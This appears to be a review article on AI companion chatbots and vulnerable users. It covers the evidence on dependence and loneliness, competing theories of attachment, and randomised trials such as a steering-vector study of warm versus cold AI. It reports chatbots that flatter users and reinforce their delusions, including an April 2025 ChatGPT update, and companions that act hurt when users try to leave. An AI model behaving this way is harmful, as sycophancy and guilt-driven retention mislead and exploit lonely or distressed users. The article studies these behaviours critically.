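# Social AI and vulnerable users: evidence on dependence, attachment and changes in conduct, and how regulators have responded

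## What social AI is, who is vulnerable and what counts as dependence

Social AI is any artificial intelligence system that responds to people emotionally and sustains something like a relationship with them. Most of these systems are chatbots, programs that converse in text or speech. Chatbots marketed as friends, confidants or romantic partners are called AI companions, and well-known examples include Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and Chai. Some people also find company or comfort in general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

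Some users, especially children, lonely people and people in distress, may come to depend on these systems in ways that leave them worse off. Research on this is new, and its findings are mixed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research with advisers from more than 30 countries, cites some studies that link heavy companion use to more loneliness and less contact with other people. In other studies, chatbots eased loneliness or had no measurable effect on dependence or social health. Some of this disagreement may be real, but some probably arises because researchers use the same words, especially "dependence", for different things.

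### How a companion chatbot works

Every AI companion runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly, a fragment at a time. The company gives the model a character through a system prompt. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, defines this in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* as a predefined set of instructions that shapes the model's behaviour, tone, constraints and role. A prompt might tell the model to play Iris, a dry-witted marine biologist who is fond of the user. The company may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that it behaves in the desired way more reliably. On many services, users write the characters themselves. Alena Radina, a media researcher writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), describes friends, romantic partners and anime figures with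 distinct personalities, most of them highly affirming.

The language model keeps no record of the user between chats. The software around it stores earlier chats, or notes drawn from them, and gives the model the useful parts along with the persona and the new message. If a user mentions on Monday that she has a job interview on Thursday, Iris can ask on Thursday evening how it went. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, distinguishes companions by this continuing relationship, whereas a general assistant's session ends once it has answered a question. Some companions also start conversations. The psychiatrist Octavian Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, notes that Character.AI can do this and alert the user by email. Because the character consists of a model, a prompt and a store of notes, the company can alter it overnight by changing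 any of them.

### The business of continued use

AI companion companies earn money from subscriptions and, increasingly, from advertising, and both depend on users coming back. Character.AI's finances are unusually well documented because its owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and its chief executive, Colin Adams, had to describe the business under oath. According to his declaration, which Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, the service had about 12 million monthly active users, who averaged about 120 minutes a day on it. Adams did not say whether that average dates from before or after the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat, a change it began in October 2025. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million in August 2026, and advertising, which the company introduced only in mid-2025, brought in about $2.5 million.

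That comes to roughly 44 cents per active user per month. The company was losing $8–9 million a month, and computing made up 45% of its costs. If that share held in August, computing alone cost about $6 million, more than the month's revenue.

These figures suggest that companion companies do not always profit when people talk longer, as is often claimed. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that computing costs rise with every conversation. A subscriber who pays a flat fee and chats for five hours a day may well cost the company more than she pays. Companies have a firmer incentive to keep people returning and renewing than to lengthen their sessions. Advertising also gives them a reason to lengthen sessions, if the adverts earn more per minute than the replies cost.

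In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed its bankruptcy on "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named the buyer as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid more than $32 million and intends to keep the platform running. A court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The buyer is to receive chat histories so that existing users can continue with their characters, but the sale excludes the accounts and data of under-18s. The company disputes that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer, but the stored conversations are part of the platform's value because existing users would have to start over without them.

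### Companions and assistants

Companions and assistants are marketed as different products, but their uses overlap. In 2026 eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17. Only 8% had ever used an AI companion, but 79% had used a companion or an assistant, and 54% of that larger group had done so for what eSafety classes as "companion-type purposes". This broad category includes advice about physical health (33%) and about what to do in a situation (33%), which a child might equally look up in a search engine. The 22% who had chatted about their feelings or about challenges in their lives are closer to what most people would call companionship. Even by this narrower measure, far more children had confided in a chatbot than had ever used an AI companion.

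Adults also confide in general-purpose chatbots. Susan Shelmerdine and Matthew Nour warned in the medical journal BMJ about emotional bonds with chatbots, and Health Tech World's *Experts issue warning over AI chatbot mental health impact* (2025), which reports on their article, lists ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot among the systems that people use as confidants. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people formed relationships with an assistant unintentionally, during productivity-focused work. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found emotional effects such as unease when a chatbot was unavailable, although very few participants used chatbots for companionship.

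People also use companion apps for things other than companionship. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) asked Character.AI users for their main purpose and found that many had several at once, so it had people rate companionship, entertainment, productivity and curiosity separately. Using a companion app is therefore weak evidence that someone treats the chatbot as a companion. A rule or study that relies on the product's label will include people who only want a game and miss people who have grown close to an assistant.

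### Who is vulnerable

A vulnerable user is a person more exposed to harm because of age, loneliness, mental illness or acute distress. Childhood, long-term isolation and psychotic illness can last for years and may shape someone's use of a chatbot throughout. Distress after a bereavement or break-up, or during a suicidal crisis, is more temporary, but it can make a person vulnerable who was not vulnerable a few months earlier. MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis* describes a grieving patient who became convinced, after prolonged conversations, that a chatbot could help her communicate with a dead loved one or digitally resurrect them.

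A company can try to establish a user's age once, at sign-up, through age assurance (any method of verifying, estimating or inferring age). It cannot know at that point that an adult will be in crisis six months later, so it has to notice the crisis from what the person writes at the time.

Vulnerable people are also likely to be over-represented among the heaviest users. Vasiliu describes a study that followed 3,843 Chinese adolescents in two waves and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. The link was explained by using AI to escape bad feelings and find social contact, not by using it for fun or for tasks. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use. They cite platform data in which about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 490,000 people a week, showed signs of an acute crisis such as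 psychosis or mania.

### One user, from habit to loss of control

Owen, an invented user, is 26 and has moved to a new city for work. He spends two hours most evenings trading stories with Iris, the marine biologist. He enjoys it, and when he goes camping without a signal he hardly thinks about it. This is frequent use. Two hours is about the average that Character.AI reported, so the hours alone are weak evidence of a problem.

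Some weeks later Owen has begun to tell Iris his news before he tells anyone else, and he feels calmer afterwards. When an update flattens the character's tone, he is sad for days, though he still plays football on Saturdays and rings his sister. Owen is now attached, meaning that he has an emotional bond that makes him seek closeness and feel distress at separation. People form such bonds with partners they perceive as safe and reliable, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that a companion is available at all hours for little or no money. Attachment is not harmful in itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, codes users as attached only if they depend emotionally on the replies or speak of the exchange as a relationship. Gratitude, a single moment of feeling understood and even deep self-disclosure are not enough on their own.

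By winter Owen turns to Iris whenever he is upset, although the chats no longer lift his mood. He skips football to be at home with the app, and when it goes down one evening he can't settle. This is emotional dependence, a reliance that persists even though it brings little benefit or crowds out other parts of life. Bengio and colleagues define it more strictly, as intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits such as self-deception. But their evidence for it includes OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional *attachment*, which they define differently from dependence.

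Observers can find it hard to distinguish dependence on an AI from a lack of alternatives. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". AI use may have replaced contact with other people, or the participant may already have had no one to talk to.

Finally, suppose Owen deletes the app four times and reinstalls it each time within a day. He needs increasingly long sessions to feel the same relief. He loses his job after weeks without proper sleep, knows why, and keeps using the app. A clinician would recognise the pattern of addiction, for which Vasiliu's criteria are loss of control, tolerance (needing more for the same effect), withdrawal, and continued use despite harm.

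Few users will necessarily follow Owen's whole path, and some may reach the same point in another way. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), a study of discussions in 14 Reddit communities, distinguishes people addicted to escapist role-play, to a pseudo-social companion, and to "epistemic rabbit holes", the endless pursuit of one more answer. Someone can lose night after night to role-play without caring much for any single character.

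### No agreed diagnosis

Owen could not be diagnosed with AI addiction because no such diagnosis exists. Psychiatrists work from two manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Both recognise gambling disorder. ICD-11 also recognises gaming disorder, which DSM-5-TR lists only as a condition for further study. Vasiliu found that neither manual mentioned chatbots as of May 2026. Psychiatrists writing in Psychiatric Times (2025) thought it was far too early to add an AI addiction diagnosis, but they wanted clinicians to ask about chatbot use when a patient's symptoms appear or worsen.

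Critics also doubt that there is anything to diagnose yet, since few studies have shown that users suffer real impairment. This is a fair objection to much of the survey work, but it applies less to individual patients whose sleep and work have plainly suffered. Their difficulties are real even without a diagnosis. Vasiliu responds with a provisional description that has four features: loss of control, impaired functioning, emotional reliance, and persistence despite known harm. He offers it as a guide for research and clinical attention and does not claim to have found a new disorder.

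His vocabulary shows how unsettled the field is. He pictures a pyramid with problematic use at the base, dependence above it and addiction at the top, each level including the one below. But he defines problematic use by impairment or distress, while allowing that a dependent person may have no well-defined impairment. Readers have to check how each research team defines "dependence."

### How researchers measure dependence and loneliness

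In practice, dependence usually means a score on a questionnaire. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight statements, one of which is about anxiety or discomfort at having no access to a chatbot. Respondents rate each from 1 to 7, and a higher total means more dependence. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* notes that the scale has no clinical cut-off, so no total marks the point where a person becomes ill. Another questionnaire, the six-item PUCAI-6, covers preoccupation, loss of control, use to manage mood, tolerance, withdrawal and conflict with the rest of life.

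Other instruments focus on the user's bond with the AI. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) introduces a scale in which one statement is about sadness and anxiety at the thought of losing the emotional connection with the AI, and another part covers guilt at neglecting it. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, adapted a measure of craving for a romantic partner by replacing the partner with AI.

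Such borrowing is common and is the main weakness of the field. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found scales adapted from work on social media, smartphones and computers. One study used items from a scale for fast-food addiction. They also found scales that combine different things in a single score. One questionnaire includes "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", which suggests loss of control; "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", which suggests attachment; and a preference for ChatGPT as a source of information, which may only mean that the respondent finds it useful. Owen could have scored quite high on such a scale in the autumn, when he was content.

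Measures of dependence can also be circular. If researchers build a questionnaire from the symptoms of addiction, high scores will look like addiction whatever their cause. *Frictionless Love* (2026), which looks for signs of addiction in accounts of companion use, counts attachment to the chatbot as one of its six signs. Newer scales do better on this point. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* lists several that score emotional reliance separately from functional reliance, the habit of handing over tasks. For now, though, the reported percentage of "dependent" users reflects the questionnaire and the threshold as much as the users. Vasiliu reports 17% and later 24% in the Chinese adolescent research and 33% among students in Zimbabwe, and there is no sound way to compare these figures.

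Measures of loneliness are better established. Many studies use the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which long predates chatbots. Respondents rate how often they feel, for example, left out or short of companionship. Because the scale measures a feeling, someone who sees other people often can still score high on it. Researchers studying whether a chatbot is displacing other people therefore have to measure contact with them separately.

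### Changes in conduct

Regulators and families worry at least as much about changes in how users behave as about what users feel, and four kinds of conduct matter most.

The most direct loss is time with other people. Social displacement occurs when time with the AI replaces time with people, as when Owen gives up football. If time with the AI replaces time watching television instead, the loss is much smaller.

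Chatbots could make people more or less likely to seek help. Someone may turn to a chatbot instead of a doctor or a parent, or it may be the first place where they dare to mention a problem. Bengio and colleagues report that specialist mental health chatbots bring small-to-moderate improvements in managing depression, but that both specialist and general models respond inconsistently to prompts about suicide.

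AI companions may also affect how people handle conflict. Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with users and flatter them, and a partner who always agrees gives people no practice in apologizing or compromising. Dagnino and colleagues raise the possibility that conversations so free of conflict make human relationships less appealing.

Self-harm and violence are the most serious and rarest outcomes. Several families have alleged in court that a chatbot contributed to a death or an attack. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition, but noted that systematic studies are lacking. A trial with a few hundred participants will hardly ever include events this rare, so most of what is known about them comes from individual cases.

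For all of these outcomes, a randomised trial is better evidence of cause than a correlation. Danish high school students who had friend-like conversations with chatbots were lonelier than non-users, according to research cited in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, but this correlation would appear whether chatbots made students lonely, lonely students sought out chatbots, or something else, such as bullying, led to both. A randomised trial assigns people to use the chatbot or not by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, and a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the chatbot.

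## Theories of how a responsive chatbot creates dependence

A trial can show that a chatbot changed people without explaining how it did so. To explain these changes, researchers have borrowed theories from the study of addiction, close relationships and earlier media, and have added one based on how companies train language models. Several of these theories could be true of the same person, so they are most useful where their predictions differ.

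### Liking less, wanting more

The pleasure an activity gives (liking) and the drive to repeat it (wanting) usually rise and fall together. The incentive-sensitization theory of drug addiction, first published in 1993, explains how wanting can increase when liking does not. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024), repeated drug use makes part of the brain's dopamine system over-responsive in some people, and the change can last for years. Dopamine drives wanting but does not produce pleasure. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant regions never sought food, yet their faces still showed normal enjoyment of a sweet taste. In susceptible people, reminders of the drug therefore trigger a growing urge to take it, even if the pleasure stays the same or falls.

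For Owen, a reminder such as a notification from Iris or just an empty evening could prompt him to return to an app that no longer comforts him. An older theory, that people keep using a drug mainly to escape withdrawal, would explain his return equally well. But if withdrawal were the only cause, his urge should fade once withdrawal ended. Incentive theory predicts that a notification could revive the urge months later, so a study that followed people long after they quit could distinguish between the two theories.

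Robinson and Berridge devised the theory to explain drug addiction and only later extended it to gambling and other behaviours, after researchers using brain imaging found similar reactions in some people. They estimate that even among people who try heroin, 25–40% become addicted. If the theory applies to chatbots at all, it probably describes a minority of users.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, applied the distinction between wanting and liking to relationship-seeking AI, which invites a bond through simulated feeling, claimed experiences and signs of personal interest. In their four-week trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, although both rose in 45%. They measured wanting by sadness when conversations ended, which attachment theory also predicts,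 so the result can't separate craving from affection. A better test would measure how strongly people respond to a notification, or how much effort they make to get back to the app. The theory would be wrong about chatbots if wanting reliably faded along with enjoyment.

### The AI as an attachment figure

Attachment theory began as an account of how infants in distress seek out their caregivers. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that users of AI companions show all four signs of attachment. They seek closeness to the AI, suffer when separated from it, and turn to it for comfort (a safe haven), and some draw confidence from it to go out and do things (a secure base).

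The bond may form easily because a companion chatbot combines qualities that people usually find in different places. A dog is always there and never judges, but it can't discuss a job interview. A friend can discuss the interview but is sometimes asleep or impatient. Each time Owen is upset and Iris answers at once with apparent care, he feels better and has more reason to turn to Iris first the next time.

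An AI that never rejects its users should matter most to people with high attachment anxiety, whom *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) describes as fearing rejection and longing for intimacy. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* found a somewhat stronger link in these people between having psychological needs met by an AI companion and depending on it problematically. This part of the theory would be wrong if securely attached people were just as prone to dependence.

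A harder problem for the theory is that a reliable attachment figure is supposed to make people more independent, so a companion that is always available should leave Owen bolder and less clingy. De Freitas answers that companions are less reliable than they seem, because updates alter their personalities and they respond badly in some crises, and that unreliable support produces anxious clinging. If so, dependence should deepen after such disruptions. De Freitas also concedes that the evidence for companions as a secure base is the most tentative of the four. According to *Human-AI attachment*, some scholars would call a bond with an AI attachment only if it provides both comfort and a secure base. A user who feels soothed but stays at home would meet only the first condition.

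De Freitas adds a second mechanism, in which the user looks after the AI. Some companions act hurt when people try to leave. A user who feels responsible for the companion would then have to abandon someone who seems to need them, as well as give up a source of comfort. If this is right, users who feel guiltier about leaving the AI should be more withdrawn from other people than users who seek the same amount of comfort from it but feel less guilt. Older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable, because they have fewer others to care for.

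### Replacing people, adding to them, or neither

One theory is displacement, in which AI replaces some of users' human contact and makes them lonelier. Another is supplementation, in which AI adds to human contact or fills hours when nobody was around. In a version of this theory for general-purpose assistants, people save time on tasks and can spend that time with friends. The third possibility is reverse causation, in which lonely people choose chatbots and the chatbots do little to change their loneliness.

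The order of events can help distinguish displacement, supplementation and reverse causation. If AI use displaces human contact, that contact must fall after AI use rises and before loneliness grows. If AI use supplements human contact, contact should hold steady or increase. If reverse causation fully explains the link between AI use and loneliness, loneliness comes first, and taking the AI away should change nothing.

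Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked AI assistants for 625 ChatGPT users for either two weeks or a single day, chosen at random. The two-week group became slightly less lonely (by a tenth of a standard deviation) and saw more people in person, with no detectable change in their working hours. This counts against reverse causation, in which loneliness leads people to use AI, as a full explanation. It also counts against the idea that assistants free up time for friends. But most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked the AI, so it may have been displacing small everyday exchanges. A companion chatbot would have to displace something more like friendship, which this trial did not test.

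Evidence on companions is less decisive. *Living with AI Companions* found that more engaged Character.AI users spent less time with people in person, which largely explained their lower well-being. But the researchers measured engagement and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so they can't say which changed first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found signs of influence both ways. Social chatbot use predicted later loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, disconnection predicted later chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict later disconnection. Evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots does not rule out displacement, because a lonely person might well turn to a chatbot and become lonelier as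 a result.

Simple displacement also does not easily explain who is harmed. It implies that people with many friends have the most to lose, but *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research in which heavy, dependent use worsened loneliness particularly among people who already lacked support. Displacement could still fit this finding if isolated users lose future contact. Owen, for instance, might have become close to the football friends he stopped seeing.

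### Training for approval

Chatbots are warm and agreeable partly because of a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply they will prefer. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If these people favour replies that support what a user already believes, the chatbot learns to agree with users.

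Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Their idealised version of training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how hard the company optimises, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief half the time and corrects it half the time, and every endorsement earns one point more than a correction. In the standard model of such comparisons, a one-point gap means that raters prefer the endorsement 73% of the time. With β at 1, the trained chatbot also endorses the belief 73% of the time. With β at 2, it does so 88% of the time, more often than the raters preferred it. The increase is small if the original model almost never endorsed the belief.

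The same mathematics applies to any behaviour that raters reward, including warmth. Kirk and colleagues argue that this is a problem because raters judge brief exchanges, while users may talk to the resulting chatbot for months. In their trial, people at first rated relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than colder versions, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session.

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how this can happen. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Some expert testers felt something was off, but the users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing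 it within days. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update included several other changes, so the episode can't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

On this account, a chatbot can become hard to leave without anyone at the company intending it. The account predicts that people's approval of the chatbot's replies in a first session will be a poor guide to how they fare months later. It explains the chatbot's behaviour but not the user's, which one of the other theories would have to explain.

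### Beliefs that harden

A chatbot's agreement could be more dangerous for people with delusions or suicidal thoughts. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues are spying on him, and the chatbot accepts the premise. He takes its fluent, confident reply as independent confirmation and returns more certain and with new details. The chatbot generates its next reply from text that now includes his messages and its own earlier replies, so it becomes more likely to agree again.

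People with psychosis may be especially exposed because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Isolation adds to the risk, and *Speaking to No One* (2026) notes that withdrawal from people who might correct the belief also helps sustain the classic two-person condition. The loop could work similarly for someone who believes that nobody would miss them, if a sympathetic reply acknowledges their pain but also accepts the belief as true. This is plausible, but the direct tests so far concern paranoia and delusion.

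Even a rational user can get caught in such a loop. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. This user could still spiral into false certainty with a sycophantic chatbot. Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts did not remove the danger, and neither did warning the user about sycophancy. Accuracy alone might not be enough because a one-sided selection of true statements can also mislead. The mathematical model shows that a spiral is possible, but it doesn't measure how often real people enter one.

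*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people and found that the chatbot's messages helped predict what users said next, even after accounting for the users' own earlier messages. This is evidence against the rival view that a chatbot merely echoes a delusion that would have developed anyway, much as radio and television have long shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while its influence on them was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which kept a delusion going once it had entered the conversation.

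This is good evidence against a pure echo, at least in these conversations, but it doesn't prove cause. Something outside the chat, such as several nights without sleep, could have affected both the user's messages and the chatbot's. Many of the logs also came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so they aren't evidence of how common such loops are.

### The case for benefit

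The qualities that might create dependence could also help people. De Freitas reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily eased loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger did, mainly because people felt heard. The relief returned with each session but did not build up over a week. Short-term relief is still a real benefit to someone who is miserable, even if it doesn't address the cause of the loneliness.

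For shy people, a chatbot may be a place to practise. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues, who asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who rehearsed it with an AI were more likely to have the conversation than those who used the AI for something unrelated, and the chatbot's supportive manner did not seem to spoil it. Dohnány and colleagues, however, worry that socially anxious people may come to prefer an AI that can't reject them and so miss the experience that would help them recover. Both could be right, because rehearsing a particular conversation is different from using the chatbot to avoid one. Researchers can check which is happening by measuring whether users later talk to people more.

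The strongest argument for AI companions is that some people have nobody else to turn to when they need someone. In another of Dunn's studies, students who exchanged messages with a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely than those who used a supportive chatbot, which did no better than keeping a journal. De Freitas objects that the paired students had first met briefly in person. Even if the result holds, not everyone has a fellow student willing to talk, especially in the middle of the night. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but should not replace better food. She also says that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who could benefit most but may also be at the greatest risk.

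Over months of use, the accounts predict the following:

| Account | Appeal of the AI | Attachment to it | Human contact | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive theory | Falls or holds steady | Urge to return grows | Falls if use takes over | Falls if use takes over |
| Attachment theory | Lasts while the AI seems reliable | Grows, most in anxious people | Rises if the AI is a secure base | Better with a secure bond, worse after disruption |
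| Displacement | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Falls first | Falls afterwards |
| Supplementation and practice | Lasts while it meets a need | May grow harmlessly | Steady or rising | Steady or better |
| Reverse causation | Highest in lonely people | Highest in lonely people | Low beforehand, then unchanged | Low beforehand, then unchanged |
| Training for approval | High at first, then fades | Grows if warmth invites it | No clear prediction | Brief lift, little lasting gain |
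| Belief-reinforcement loop | Lasts while the AI agrees | Grows with trust in the AI | Falls as the user avoids doubters | Falls, severely for a few |

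## Trials in which people were assigned a chatbot for weeks

Most of these theories concern months of use, but the trials that can test them have lasted one to four weeks. The trials are still the best evidence on whether the chatbot itself changes people, because they assign participants to chatbots at random. The most detailed is by Kirk and colleagues, who varied the strength of an AI's relationship-seeking behavior and tracked what happened to its users.

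### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues, mostly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran two trials between April and June 2025. In the first, 2,028 UK adults signed up to chat with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the second, 1,506 other adults from the same pool had a single session and answered questions again a month later. Both samples matched the UK population on age, gender and race.

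All participants talked to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model from Meta, which the researchers adjusted with a steering vector. A language model converts each fragment of text into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's list at one of the layers. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply invited a bond and the other avoided one. Adding the vector made replies that invited a bond more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely.

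The researchers changed the model's numbers *h* to *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the steering vector and λ sets how much of it is added. At λ = +1 they added one copy of the vector, at −1 they subtracted one, and at 0 they left the model unchanged. They also used +0.5 and −0.5. If a user described a bad day at work, the model might claim to know the feeling at +1 but only list some options at −1.

The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be warm or cold, because participants might have changed an instructed model's behavior by asking. In simulated chats where users demanded a change of manner halfway through, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for the steered model.

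The vector also made the model more sycophantic, raising its score on sycophancy tests from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trials used a narrower range of λ, but people who got a warmer AI probably also got a more flattering one, and the results can't separate the effects of warmth and flattery.

Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, and to use an AI with or without access to their earlier chats. The main comparison is between the warm versions (+0.5 and +1) and the cold ones (−0.5 and −1). Because every group had an AI, this comparison measures the effect of warmth rather than the effect of having an AI.

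### Appeal fell while attachment grew

People rated the warm AI as more engaging than the cold one by 11 points out of 100 in the first session, but by only 4 points in the twentieth. Novelty wearing off explains only part of this change, because slightly more than half of it came from people finding the cold AI more engaging over time. Ratings of the cold AI rose by 0.19 points per session, while ratings of the warm AI fell by 0.17. People did not find the warm AI more helpful overall.

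Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. This measure of separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm AI. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. The rise came mainly from the final week, when people were about to lose their daily chats altogether, so it looks more like sadness at an ending than a need that grew steadily all month.

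Warmth also increased reliance, but only by about 3 points. Reliance here covers wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on what it said. The topic had a larger effect, with people who discussed their emotional lives scoring 9 points higher than people who debated policy. This gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. People may therefore rely more on a cool-mannered chatbot they consult about personal problems than on a warm one they use for something else.

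People felt less understood by the AI as the month went on. Kirk and colleagues therefore argue that participants' growing attachment was not the healthy kind found in a good marriage, where early excitement also fades but the couple become closer. The decline in feeling understood was steeper with the warmer versions, although people felt more understood by those on average.

The researchers also looked for evidence that did not rely on self-reported feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Although this took extra time for no extra pay, 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a single-session trial, but people were not randomly assigned between the two trials. Warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on this measure, partly because many people also said goodbye to the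 coldest AI. The difference was clearer in people's inclination to seek AI companionship in future, which was 6 points higher among users of the warm AI.

Appeal, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of around λ = +0.5, and people liked the model less at +1. Kirk and colleagues had another AI grade 100 commercial and open models for warmth and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28. If that is right, ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the level people found most appealing.

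The researchers detected no benefit to participants' emotional or social health. Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety and well-being, which the researchers combined into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. The estimated effect on social health was 0.04 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. The warm AI left people in a slightly better mood straight after a chat, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

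People who talked about their emotional lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues think this was probably a missed benefit rather than direct harm, because the emotional group was no worse off than people who had only a single session, while the policy group was doing better. This is a reasonable reading, but it again relies on comparing two trials, and people were not randomly assigned between them.

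### One extra case in eleven

Because averages can hide a minority who react differently, Kirk and colleagues fitted separate trends to each participant's liking (how engaging and likeable they found the AI) and wanting (their separation distress). In 23.0% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependence. In 13.8%, liking rose while wanting fell, which they call healthy satiation. For everyone else, liking and wanting rose or fell together.

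To see how much the AI contributed, the researchers compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm AI and people who discussed policy with a cold one. The odds of the dependence pattern were 1.70 times as high in the warm, emotional group. The researchers converted this into a "number needed to harm" of 11, meaning that for every 11 people who had the warm, emotional chats instead of the cold policy ones, about one more would show the pattern.

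The conversion depends on how common the pattern is in the comparison group, because an odds ratio of 1.70 does not mean 70% more cases. A comparison rate of about 18% fits both of the published figures:

- Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening. For the cold, political group they are 0.18 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.22.
- Multiplying by 1.70 gives odds of about 0.373 for the warm, emotional group.
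- Converting back to a probability, 0.373 ÷ 1.373 is about 27%.
- The difference between the groups is about 9.2 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.092 is about 11.

Starting from 23.0% would give about 9 instead of 11, but 23.0% is the average for all participants, including those with the warm AI. The number for warmth alone, regardless of topic, is 23.

About 27 in 100 people showed the pattern after warm, emotional chats, and about 18 in 100 did after cold, political ones. The second figure is a reason for caution, because those people had spent a month debating policy with an AI built to be cold, and it is hard to believe that many of them were becoming dependent on it. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a very small drop in liking counts as much as a large one. Liking also fell on average with the warm AI and rose with the cold one, which alone would put more of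 the warm AI's users in the dependence category.

"Harm" is a standard term in epidemiology, but it is also too strong a word here. Kirk and colleagues did not show that people with this pattern slept worse, saw less of their friends or suffered in any other way. The calculation supports only the conclusion that warm, emotional chats make it more common for people to miss an AI they are enjoying less.

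### What memory added

Kirk and colleagues tested whether stored notes of earlier chats strengthen a user's bond with an AI companion. They gave half of the AIs summaries of the participant's earlier chats, including personal facts, feelings and any advice the AI had offered. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember them, participants gave it 84 out of 100 if it had the summaries and 33 if it did not.

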